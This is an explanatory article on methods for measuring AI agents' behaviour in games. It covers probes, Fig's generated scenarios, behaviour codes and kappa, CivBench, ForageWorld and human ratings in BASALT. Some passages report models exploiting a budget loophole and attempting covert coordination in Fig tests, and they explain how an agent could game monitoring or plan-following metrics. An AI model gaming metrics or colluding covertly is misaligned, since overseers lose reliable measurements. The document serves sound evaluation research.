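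In hide and seek, later checkpoints were better at both hiding and seeking. Hiding improved for a while, then seeking, in alternation. The checkpoints hadn't trained against each other, which would have explained this pattern, and hide and seek wasn't among the training games. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the relevant skills in other games, such as those where it had to keep another player in view.

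In the conflict probe, the agent could put either a purple or a yellow ball on an orange floor. Both balls were equally far away, but the other player needed the yellow one somewhere else. Later checkpoints were more likely to choose purple, even though this didn't generally earn them more. The paper plausibly interprets this as conflict avoidance, but the experiment used only one world and one set of colours, so a growing preference for purple balls could produce much the same result. Swapping the colours would help rule that out.

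Chicken is a game in which each player does best by dominating a cooperative opponent, but both get nothing if both try to dominate. As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself but dominated more against very early checkpoints. The rules may explain this difference more simply than the idea that the agent takes advantage of weak players. An agent could score by cooperating only if the other player was looking at a yellow pyramid, and by dominating only if the other player was not. A poorly trained opponent that never found the pyramid would make cooperation impossible. Stooke and colleagues similarly point out that cooperation needs two capable players.

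The checkpoints all come from one training run, so the experiment measures precisely how that agent developed but does not show that another run would go the same way.

### Testing whether a skill carries over

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI described hide-and-seek agents that went through six recognisable stages of strategy. But they argued that judging progress by watching would become unmanageable as environments grew larger and more open-ended.

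The researchers didn't think the usual numbers were enough either. When two teams improve together, their rewards may barely change. Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses, can show that an agent has improved but not whether it has learned a new strategy or got better at an old one. The researchers also tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps, but the total distance doesn't indicate where the objects went.

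So the researchers built five transfer tests, which check whether skills from one game help an agent in another. In four of them, they reset the trained network's last layer and trained the network further on the new task. In the counting test, they kept the network fixed and trained only a small add-on to read the answer from its memory. They compared the results with those of networks that started from scratch and networks that had trained by exploring unfamiliar states.

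| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agent |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration-trained agent |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
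| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The most surprising result is that the agents spent much of their training building shelters, but this didn't help them learn to build one around a cylinder. Anyone watching them train would naturally say that they had learned how to build shelters. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, also did about as well on the two construction tests as agents from later stages.

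Baker and colleagues suspected that the skills were hard to reuse because they were entangled with the rest of what the network had learned. If so, the agents could build a fort when seekers were coming but had no separate building skill to use elsewhere. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, and another possibility is that extra training damages an existing skill before the agent finds a use for it. Still, the experiment makes "the agents learned to build shelters" a narrower claim than it appears from the videos.

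The tests also detected changes that a viewer could easily miss. Performance on lock and return rose from stage to stage and ended 20 percent higher than it began, which suggests better memory and navigation. Object counting got worse after the first stage. The differences were mostly small, though, and four of the tests used only three training runs each.

### Fig: writing probes automatically

Building probes by hand takes time, and researchers tend to test what they have already thought of. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) automates much of the work for language models playing text games. It starts with a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal or sabotage. Language models break the behaviour into more specific ones, write the scoring criteria, and either choose a suitable game from a catalogue of 135 or invent one. *Fig* then changes the game's rules, the opponents or what the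 player knows, so that the behaviour is useful but not necessary.

Another model turns the design into a working game and writes automatic checks for whether the behaviour is present, nearly present or absent. Fig tests the game with two scripted players, one that performs the behaviour and one that takes an acceptable alternative. If their actions or outcomes are identical, Fig rejects the game.

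Fig separately scores whether the player attempted the behaviour, whether the player carried it out, and whether it had the intended effect. A sealed-bid auction shows why this distinction is useful. The player has 100 coins to bid on three items. Under the normal rules, bids of 70, 70 and 0 fail because they total 140. In the altered game, the program checks each bid against the 100 coins separately, so the same bids are allowed and the player can overspend.

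Players tried to exploit the budget in 2 of 15 normal games and never succeeded. In the altered game, they tried in 13 of 15 and succeeded in all 13. A single yes-or-no label would have either missed the failed attempts or grouped them with the successful ones. However, players in the altered game were also told about the changed budget check and faced a scripted opponent, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these changes. A player who has been told that overspending works may also reasonably see it as part of the game.

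Gu and colleagues tested five models on 204 scenarios covering six behaviours, with three runs per model. On average, the models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2 percent of episodes. The rate was 79.6 percent for cooperation and 13.3 percent for covert coordination (secretly working with another player).

These rates don't show how much Fig's changes contributed, because models might have behaved the same way in the original games. Of the 177 scenarios based on existing games, only 60 had a valid control. In those 60, the changes raised the attempt rate by 10.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.2 to 18.1. The rate at which models carried out the behaviour rose by 7.3 points, but the interval ran from −0.2 to 15.2, so the true effect could be zero. The changes made almost no difference to how often models attempted covert coordination.

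Telling players to explore the game for useful strategies, rather than just to win, raised the average attempt rate from 47.3 to 57.1 percent on a matched set of trials. The models also ran with little or no reasoning, and the reasoning setting had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. The results describe how these models played under these conditions, and Gu and colleagues don't present them as a safety ranking.

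Scripted opponents can make a scenario unrealistic. In one trading game, an opponent controlled partly by a language model announced that cooperation was over. When the player later accepted the opponent's earlier plan, the scripted part still made the first concession. Human reviewers judged 29 of 30 episodes with such mixed opponents realistic, compared with 13 of 30 with fully scripted ones. But the first two reviewers agreed only about as often as chance would predict, before a third settled the disputed cases. The mixed-opponent episodes also came from six games, while the scripted ones came from 30, so the improvement is hard to measure.

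Cost is another limit, since building the scenarios for one behaviour takes about $210 before anyone runs the models on them. Also, a model that betrays a partner in a text game might not betray one in real work.

A player can also misunderstand the game. In "Lantern Berths", a game that Fig invented to test covert coordination, one model kept mistaking the number of players in a berth for a payoff. It wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it and then tried to recruit others. The recruiting looked like the target behaviour, but the model was responding to a betrayal that hadn't happened.

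## Turning observed behaviour into measurements

To measure how often models coordinate in secret, a researcher has to decide whether the mistaken recruiting in "Lantern Berths" counts. This requires a behaviour code, a written definition that lets different observers label the same event in the same way. With codes, researchers can turn an impression such as "this agent plans ahead" into a count or a rate, and check whether someone else would get the same number.

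### Writing a behaviour code

Biologists have long measured animal behaviour by watching recordings and building an ethogram, which *Behavioural repertoires in moving crowds* describes as a structured list of all the behaviours observed. Counting those behaviours requires strict definitions. Under the *COMPASS Guidelines for Conducting Welfare-Focused Research into Behaviour Modification of Animals*, behaviours should be clearly defined, mutually exclusive and usable by independent observers, which rules out descriptions like "intense stare" that another observer can't verify. By that standard, "the agent reverses direction at least twice in ten steps" is a better code for a game agent than "the agent hesitates".

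Studies are hard to compare without shared definitions. *Bridging Gaps in Panthera leo Ethograms*, a review of 40 studies of lions, found that they used from 2 to 15 categories of behaviour. None of the studies explicitly defined the anatomical terms in its descriptions or supplied pictures or video.

Researchers can start from a ready-made list of codes or from the episodes. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, start from the episodes. Grounded theory is a social science method in which a reader describes individual incidents, groups the descriptions into categories, and keeps reading until new material adds almost no new categories. Lu and colleagues have language models do this work. Each description is two to five words long and comes with the steps it covers and a short quotation from the log, so a person can check it. For *AgentRx*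 (2026), human annotators kept a similar record of each failure, with the step number, a concrete description and a reason.

The automated categories covered 73 to 91 percent of the failure types that human experts had listed for three sets of tasks. They also included behaviours that the experts' lists had missed or merged. In one set, agents announced a change of plan and never carried it out. The experts' labels each belonged to a single stage, such as planning or acting, so none fitted. In an online shopping task, agents switched between paging through results and restarting the search. The existing label, "inefficient plan", grouped this with other problems that need different fixes.

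### Where a code stops

Most of the work in writing a code goes into the borderline cases. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from ALEM, a survival game in which three language models gather resources, build and fight. The models can send messages and keep private notes, and some tasks succeed only if two or three models act in the same step.

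One of the nine codes, "ordered plan", applies only if the text sets out at least two concrete future actions, in order, beyond the agent's current one. "Moving North to search for the ladder" doesn't count, because it contains only the current action and a goal. Under the instructions, mentioning a word is also not enough.

This last rule exists because Tessera and colleagues had also tried counting words. When they turned off reasoning in Gemma 4 31B, the share of its notes containing words such as "will", "next" or "then" rose from 36.6 to 73.9 percent, while its scores fell on both coordinated tasks and all others. Gemma may have moved its planning into the notes to make up for the missing reasoning, as Tessera and colleagues suggest, or it may just have written longer notes. They didn't apply the "ordered plan" code to those runs, which could have helped to show which explanation was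 right.

The researchers did apply the labelling to ordinary runs. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each text without being told which model had written it, how hard the game was or which episode it came from. The researchers left out steps on which an agent was asleep or dead, because the harness copied the previous note on those steps and an old plan would have counted again. Among the remaining notes, 68.7 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's contained an ordered plan, compared with 32.5 percent of Gemma's.

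### From a count to a rate

When researchers turn a count into a rate, their choice of what to divide by can change the conclusion. In ALEM, teams of GPT-5.4 traded items 48.9 times per run on average and revived fallen teammates 3.4 times. Teams of Gemini traded 29.3 times and revived 6.9 times. The number of revivals per fallen teammate would be a fairer way to compare how well the teams look after their members, because a team whose members rarely fall has few chances to revive anyone.

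Tessera and colleagues measured how often a model's notes or messages contained a plan at steps where its reasoning contained one. The rate was 88.8 percent for Gemini and 60.3 percent for Gemma. It is a better indication of whether plans survive from one step to the next than a count of plans would be, but it doesn't establish that the plan in the notes or messages was the same as the one in the reasoning. For Gemini, the researchers also had only a summary of the reasoning.

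### Cohen's kappa

Two observers can agree often without sharing any understanding of a code. If each of them labels 10 percent of steps as "plan" and picks those steps at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of steps. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the observers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that researchers calculate pₑ by multiplying, for each label, the share of items to which the first observer gave it by the share to which the second observer gave it, then adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

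CivBench, the Civilization VI benchmark, provides a worked case. A language model labelled the plans that agents had written down as executed, partly executed or not executed. One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the same plans independently. Andrews and colleagues report 92 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.87. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

pₑ = (0.92 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.38

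The two labellers would have agreed on about 38 of the 100 plans by chance. They agreed on 54 more than that, out of a possible 62, which gives a kappa of 0.87. With only 100 plans, the 95 percent interval for kappa runs from roughly 0.78 to 0.96.

Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when a behaviour is rare. Tessera and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label 717 texts twice, and two of their codes make a useful comparison. Chance agreement here is calculated from how often the first pass used each code.

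| Code | Share of texts | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered plan | 49.7% | 87.0% | about 50% | 0.74 |
| Teammate's commitment | 7.9% | 95.1% | about 85% | 0.66 |

The second code has the higher agreement and the lower kappa because most of the agreement is on texts that plainly contain no commitment. If both passes used the code equally often, the second pass confirmed only about 39 of the roughly 57 texts that the first pass labelled as commitments. The gap between agreement and kappa can be even wider. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), one label had 99 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

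For rare codes, *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) also reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa. With two possible labels, this equals 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed agreement, which gives 0.90 for the commitment code. However, two observers who both missed every instance of a rare behaviour would score a perfect 1. It is safer to publish the observed agreement, the ordinary kappa and the number of times each observer used the code.

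### Getting observers to agree

Annotators often disagree when they first label agents' behaviour. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement on how to label AI agents' failures started at a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts needed five rounds of revising their definitions to reach 0.85.

Agreement reached after long discussion may partly reflect the discussion, so the final test should use material that nobody has discussed. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, did this for a general vocabulary of agent actions. Two of them used 30 sentences to find and clarify ambiguous definitions, fixed the definitions, and then independently labelled 20 new sentences. Kappa was 0.87 for the ten broad actions, such as planning or retrieval, and 0.72 for the 46 finer ones.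 Agreement typically drops like this when codes are finer. The test was small enough that a single extra disagreement would lower kappa by roughly 0.05 or more. The sentences also came from research papers describing agents, and these descriptions are tidier than the agents' own logs.

Even one observer can change standards without noticing. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a human coder to check automatic labels of conversations between people and an AI assistant. For the code "think aloud", the coder's agreement with the automatic labels was 0.40 on the first 65 turns and 0.67 on the other 85, labelled after a break. The coder then relabelled the first 65 in a new order without seeing the earlier labels. The coder's two sets of labels for "think aloud" agreed with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for every other code. Mixing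 old and new episodes and repeating some of them makes this drift visible.

A high kappa shows that observers apply a code consistently, but the code may still not measure what its name suggests, because the observers may share the same mistake. A high kappa is even weaker evidence when the same model produced both sets of labels, as in ALEM, where nobody measured agreement with human coders.

### CivBench: checking on rivals and keeping to plans

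In CivBench, a language model plays Civilization VI against the game's built-in opponents. It has 76 tools for reading the state of the game and acting on it, and it gets information only by calling them. A person playing the game sees scores, maps and warnings on the screen without having to request them. An agent that never calls the right tool can lose to a rival's religious victory without any warning that the rival was close to winning.

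Every model received the same playbook of written advice, refined over ten earlier games. The advice included checking all rivals' progress towards victory every 20 turns. Each turn, the agent had to fill in a diary that included concrete plans for the next five to ten turns.

Andrews and colleagues analysed 23 complete runs by four models. The models won three games between them, far too few to rank them by wins, and final scores didn't separate them either. Of the 13 measures the researchers tried, how much of the map a model had explored by turn 100 differed most consistently between models. The p-value was 0.0065, or about 0.08 after a strict correction for trying 13 measures, so the difference is worth investigating further but isn't established.

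The first of their two behavioural measures is the Proactive Monitoring Rate:

PMR = strategic monitoring calls / all calls except infrastructure calls

Agents use monitoring calls to check on the wider game, such as diplomacy or progress towards victory. The monitoring rate is the share of an agent's calls that are monitoring calls, excluding infrastructure calls such as ending the turn. An agent that made 40 monitoring calls out of 2,500 non-infrastructure calls would have a rate of 1.6 percent. Average rates for the four models ranged from 0.96 to 2.13 percent.

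A low percentage isn't necessarily a fault. An agent that moves a large army one unit at a time makes many more calls, which lowers the percentage even if it checks on rivals just as often. Andrews and colleagues note that a higher percentage isn't necessarily better. Stronger evidence of a fault is that the agents checked progress towards victory only once every 30 to 75 turns, when the playbook recommended every 20.

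In all 20 games that agents lost, the victory tool would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent never called the tool during the last 20 turns. This is about what the agents' usual checking intervals would predict. An agent that checks every 30 turns has a one in three chance of missing a 20-turn window, and one that checks every 75 turns has a nearly three in four chance. The agents didn't monitor more as the end approached. Nobody knows how many of the eight games an earlier warning would have saved, since it may already have been too late to stop the rival.

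The second measure, RAG@10, compares the diary with what the agent did in the following ten turns. RAG stands for "reflection–action gap", although a higher value means a smaller gap:

RAG@10 = (executed + ½ × partly executed) / all commitments

If an agent makes ten commitments, executes four and partly executes three, it scores (4 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.55. The unexecuted commitments in CivBench included founding a second city and checking victory progress.

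| Model | Runs | Wins | Defeats with no check in the last 20 turns | RAG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | not measured |

The researchers tried other limits in case ten turns was too strict. Across all three models, the score was 40.8 percent after five turns, 57.7 after ten and 63.4 after 20. Within ten turns, the agents had done most of what they were going to do. After 20, they had not carried out 27.5 percent of their commitments at all.

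Claude won the most games and had the lowest RAG@10, but we can conclude little from that. The researchers used a small, non-random sample of 142 commitments from 27 diary entries in 13 runs. They lost another seven entries, six of them GPT-5.4's, because the labelling model's output was unusable. The confidence intervals for the three models overlap, and they are probably too narrow because the calculation treats commitments from the same game as independent.

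Andrews and colleagues caution that RAG@10 measures whether agents follow plans the playbook told them to write, which may differ from the plans they would make unprompted. The score also doesn't distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning. If an agent plans to found a city and a rival settles on the site first, dropping the plan is the right decision but still counts as a failure. The labelling model, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to the same family as one of the players, though Claude's low score doesn't suggest bias in its favour.

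A reader of the logs could address the replanning problem by marking, for each abandoned commitment, whether the situation had changed. This would need another code and another test of agreement. Without it, the figures support the claim that these agents often didn't do what they had written down, but not that they forgot or were careless.

### ForageWorld: studying agents like animals

Language models produce text, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually leaves only a record of its positions, actions and network activity. Biologists have roughly the same kinds of data on animals, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues borrowed methods from animal research.

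The ForageWorld environment is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees only the 9 by 11 around it. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. It eats cows, which gather in scattered patches. The patches run out as the agent eats and refill slowly, so it has to keep moving between them. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena with a different layout. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half, and has no term for exploring or taking a particular route.

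The agent's network has 512 units whose activity carries over from step to step and serves as its memory. In the main version, the researchers also trained the network to predict the agent's position relative to where it started.

#### Path analysis

Path analysis means plotting where the agent went and measuring the shape of its route. One of the measures was the entropy of the agent's position:

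H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time the agent spends on square i. An agent that never moves has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally between four squares has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy measures how widely the agent spread its time, but a systematic search and an aimless walk over the same squares can have the same value. The researchers therefore also tracked the agent's distance from its starting point and its return visits to each patch, and drew its paths.

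The drawings show that in a new arena, the agent walks out in a loop back to its starting point, then repeats this in other directions until it has seen most of the arena. After that it mostly walks straight from one known patch to another, with some exploring on the way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues hadn't expected such an orderly search, and nobody could have inferred it from the reward. They compare the loops with those of ants and bees. This comparison is the weakest part of the analysis because it relies on how the drawings look, and the published paths are representative examples.

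A program also sorted the agent's movements into three types by step size and turning angle. Short-range movement clustered around food, and medium-range movement often coincided with predators. This is a useful check on the drawings because the program grouped the movements without any information about food or predators.

The same measures show how the behaviour developed. Early in training, agents stayed near the starting point for long periods, a behaviour the researchers call "fishing". Around iteration 20,000, several measures changed abruptly, as agents travelled farther and made many more tools. The paper's settings also place pruning, which removes most of the network's connections, at step 20,000. If iterations and steps are the same unit, pruning may have contributed to the change.

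#### Which patch the agent goes back to

To find out what drew an agent back to one patch instead of another, the researchers used a logistic regression. It estimates the probability p that the agent chooses a patch from several facts about the patch's history:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Each x is one fact, such as how many cows the agent had seen there. Each b is estimated from the data and measures how strongly that fact is associated with the choice when the other facts stay the same. The model covered 7,978 decisions by five agents, with each decision defined as the moment 50 steps before the agent ate.

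| History of the patch | Coefficient | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | −0.598 | Prefers patches visited more recently |
| Cows seen | 0.531 | Prefers patches with more cows |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position | 0.095 | Slightly prefers patches where the error was larger |
| Predator encounters | −0.093 | Slightly avoids patches with predators |
| Earlier eating | −0.080 | Slightly prefers patches where it has eaten less |
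| Time spent there | −0.064 | Unclear |
| Drinking | 0.007 | No clear effect |

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. One more unit on the scale for cows multiplies the odds of choosing a patch by e^0.531 ≈ 1.7. The paper describes the result for time spent as a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the coefficient in its table is negative, which would normally mean the opposite.

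The regression is good evidence that the agents weren't wandering at random between patches. It is less clear why recency has the largest effect. In their 2026 summary, the researchers suggest that the agent may remember recent patches better. But distance isn't among the seven facts, and a patch the agent has just left is usually close by, so an agent that preferred nearby food could produce the same coefficient. The analysis also starts from meals, so it leaves out trips on which the agent set off for a patch and never ate. The seven facts explain a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.12 (0 would mean they didn't help at all).

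#### Reading positions from the network

In the third method, decoding, the researchers recorded the activity of the agent's 512 internal units at every step. They then fitted a linear formula to estimate from this activity where the agent was a given number of steps earlier or would be a given number of steps later. They fitted it on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the last quarter, to make sure that its accuracy didn't come only from the similarity of neighbouring steps.

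For positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past and future, the formula beat a baseline based on the agent's average movement. It worked when positions were measured from the starting point but failed when they were measured relative to the agent's body.

The past positions are evidence of memory, which fits with the finding that agents without a memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. The future positions are harder to interpret. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take them as a strong indicator of planning, but an agent near the edge of the arena will probably be nearer the middle 100 steps later whether or not it has a plan, and an agent with fixed habits is also predictable.

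When the researchers removed the extra training task, in which the network predicted its own position, decoding fell to chance. The network therefore didn't learn a readable representation of its position from foraging alone, or at least not one that this formula could decode.

#### When the reward curves looked alike

Several of these comparisons involve agents whose rewards gave little sign of how they differed.

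Agents that could see only what was in front of them learned faster at first, but according to the paper, their final performance did not reflect major differences in behaviour. These agents began travelling long distances earlier in training and searched small areas more densely. Their movement data stop midway through training, so the data show that the agents learned differently, but not how much the fully trained agents differed.

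Pruning 90 percent of the network's connections didn't lower performance, and it made the agent's position easier to decode. Removing the position task didn't affect performance in small arenas but lowered it in large ones. The agent's paths looked much the same with or without the task, and only decoding showed that the network had lost information about position.

In another test, the researchers made agents unable to hurt predators. The agents survived about as long as before and moved in much the same way. This similarity means that the ordinary agents stayed alive by avoiding predators and hardly depended on fighting them.

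### What a metric leaves out

Each of these measures is narrower than the question that prompted it. Attention to rivals is measured as a share of tool calls, which doesn't show whether the agent understood the answers or acted on them. Following plans is measured by RAG@10, which gives 0.55 to an agent that executes four commitments, half-finishes three and drops three. It gives the same score to an agent that executes one and half-finishes nine, although the two would need very different advice.

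RAG@10 also weights every commitment equally, so forgetting to move a scout counts as much as forgetting to defend the capital. It therefore helps to publish the coded events with the rate, each with its step number and a quotation, so that readers can check what the rate is based on.

Training an agent to improve a metric makes the metric even less informative. If the agent with 40 monitoring calls out of 2,500 called the victory tool 300 more times in a row, its monitoring rate would rise from 1.6 to 12.1 percent (340 / 2,800), but the extra calls would give it no new information. An agent rewarded for RAG@10 could write down only trivial plans, or keep heading for a site that a rival has already taken. Neither agent would have to play any better. This is the same problem as in CoastRunners, except that the agent is exploiting a behavioural measure instead of the game's points. The measures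 in CivBench were informative partly because the researchers hadn't used them as rewards.

ForageWorld offers a partial counterexample. Training the agent to predict its own position improved its performance in large arenas. This target is hard to game because the simulator records the true position, so the agent can only do well by keeping track of where it is. Tool calls and written plans can't be checked against a known correct answer in this way. However, training on position also meant that the researchers could no longer treat finding the agent's position represented in the network as evidence that it had learned to track its position on its own.

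Developers have other ways to help an agent notice threats. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduling the checks automatically or having the interface announce urgent information, though they haven't tested either. A developer could try one of these and see whether the agent loses fewer games to threats it could have foreseen. They could keep the monitoring rate out of training so that they can still use it to measure what changed.

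## Asking people to judge which agent did better

A researcher can count tool calls or completed plans because someone has written down what each one is. Some tasks can't be scored this way. If an agent has to build a house in the style of a Minecraft village, a scoring program would need definitions of a house and of the village's style. A person who plays Minecraft can judge both by looking at the result. For tasks like this, human judgement is the only measure, and there is no separate score to check it against.

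The best-documented case is the MineRL BASALT competition, held in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents are now old, but the organisers published nearly everything about how people judged them. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) set four Minecraft tasks in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*. An agent had to find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen in a village and get a pair of animals into it, or build a house that matched the village without damaging anything. None of the tasks had a reward function, and teams could train their agents almost any way they liked.

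### What the judges saw

In 2022, the organisers ran the agents in a fixed set of game worlds and recorded videos. A judge read the task description, then watched two videos side by side of different players attempting that task. Both players began from the same starting point so that neither had an easier world.

The judge then filled in a form. The form for the waterfall task began with questions about whether each player had created a waterfall and had ended the video looking at one that a player had made. The judge next compared the players on four points: who moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. Finally, the judge chose the better player overall, or a draw, and gave a reason of at least 100 characters.

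Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the results in *BEDD*. The judges were 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They spent 273 hours making 3,049 comparisons, which contain 27,905 separate judgements. The comparisons covered 17 players: programs from 13 teams, a baseline program that imitated recordings of people, a program that acted at random, and two human experts who helped create the dataset.

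The answers to the detailed questions explain some of the judges' overall choices. The winning program, from team GoUp, created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to the human players' but did much worse on location and photography. In the cave task, it went to places where caves were likely and still struggled to find one, which suggests that its cave detector was the weak part. The answers also provide a check on the judges, because a random player should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, which it can easily do without achieving anything.

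A player can win a comparison without completing the task. In the cave task, one judge wrote that they preferred a player who had explored a lot over one who had stood idle, and didn't mention a cave at all.

### How TrueSkill turns choices into ratings

To get a ranking from thousands of separate choices, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. It gives each agent a mean, μ, which is the best estimate of its skill, and an uncertainty, σ. It also assumes that an agent's performance varies from match to match by a typical amount β, with a default of 25/6, or about 4.2. Ignoring draws, the chance that agent A beats agent B is:

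P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

The function Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. It gives 50 percent at 0 and about 84 percent at 1.

Suppose A's mean is 5 points above B's and both have an uncertainty of 1. The denominator is √(34.7 + 1 + 1) ≈ 6.06, and 5 / 6.06 ≈ 0.83, so A should win about 80 percent of the time. If both agents were new, with the default uncertainty of 25/3, the same lead would give A only about a 65 percent chance.

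Each result then changes the ratings. By default, new agents start with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. If one new agent beats another, its mean rises to about 29.2, the loser's falls to about 20.8, and both uncertainties shrink to 7.2. If two agents have equal means and uncertainties of 1, a win moves each mean by only about 0.13. The older Elo system also updates ratings after every match, but it doesn't record how uncertain they are. The BASALT organisers used the uncertainties to pick the next pair of videos, so that judges spent less time on comparisons with an obvious answer.

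TrueSkill places all agents on a single scale, which is a poor fit when one agent is better at caves and another at waterfalls. The organisers therefore rated each task separately and converted the ratings to a common scale before averaging them:

normalised rating = (x − m) / max(s, 1)

Here x is an agent's mean for the task, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of these means over all the agents. The minimum of 1 prevents the division from magnifying trivial differences when everyone performs alike and s is tiny. It was useful in 2021, when nobody made much progress on the house task and every normalised rating fell between −0.12 and 0.18.

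### The 2022 ratings

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the ratings for each task. A rating of 0 is average for the group.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
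| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random play | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The best program was rated 1.05 above the baseline and 1.44 below the weaker of the two experts. Like a game score, a rating doesn't show how a program got its result. GoUp's house-builder, for example, followed hand-written sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. The organisers gave separate prizes for interesting research, and two of the three teams that won them had ratings below the baseline.

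The ratings also have no meaning outside the group of players being compared. The team KAIROS came first in 2021 with an average rating of 0.67 and got −0.36 in 2022. This drop doesn't show that its agents got worse, because both the other players and the team's method had changed.

Even within one year, small gaps may be noise. The top three averages in 2021 were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, thought a second evaluation could plausibly have ranked those teams differently. KAIROS led almost entirely because of one task, scoring 2.81 for waterfalls and between −0.23 and 0.15 for everything else.

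In 2021, judges called 80 percent of comparisons a draw. In 2022, the share of draws ranged from 28 percent for caves to 44 percent for animal pens. The agents had improved, partly because teams could start from OpenAI's pretrained Minecraft agent, and the improvement may have made differences easier to see. But the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, who may have been less inclined to answer "draw".

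### Comparing, grading, or pass and fail

The argument for comparing agents in pairs is that judges find it hard to grade a half-finished task on its own. One judge might give an animal pen with a gap in the fence and one chicken inside 3 out of 10 and another might give it 6, though both would prefer it to an empty field. However, the comparison only ranks the agents relative to each other, so one of them still comes first even if they all fail.

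| Format | Question for the judge | What the result means | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which player did better? | A position within this group | The winner may have failed the task |
| Pass or fail | Did the player do what the instruction asked? | A success rate | A near miss counts the same as doing nothing |
| Graded scale | How good was this, from 1 to 5? | An average grade for each quality | Judges use the scale differently |

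DeepMind mostly grades its agents pass or fail. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini model that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Where possible, a program checks the simulator's state or on-screen text to see whether the agent has carried out an instruction. For tasks in six commercial games where such a check was hard to write, people watched videos and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Because raters don't always agree, five people judged each video independently. DeepMind also had people compare attempts side by side and choose the one that followed the instruction more successfully.

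A success rate is easier to interpret than a TrueSkill rating, but it still needs a point of comparison. DeepMind had experienced players attempt the same tasks under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and players often ran out of time, so DeepMind also reported their success rate without limits. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the average success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to the human rate. The size of the remaining gap depends partly on which of the two human rates is used. Success rates from different years aren't always comparable either. DeepMind made its tests harder after SIMA 1 came out, and SIMA 1 scored lower on the new tests than it had on the original ones.

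SIMA 2's results were similar on the tasks that people rated and the tasks that programs checked. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the raters were accurate, because the tasks were different. Researchers could test this directly by having people rate videos of tasks that a program can also check.

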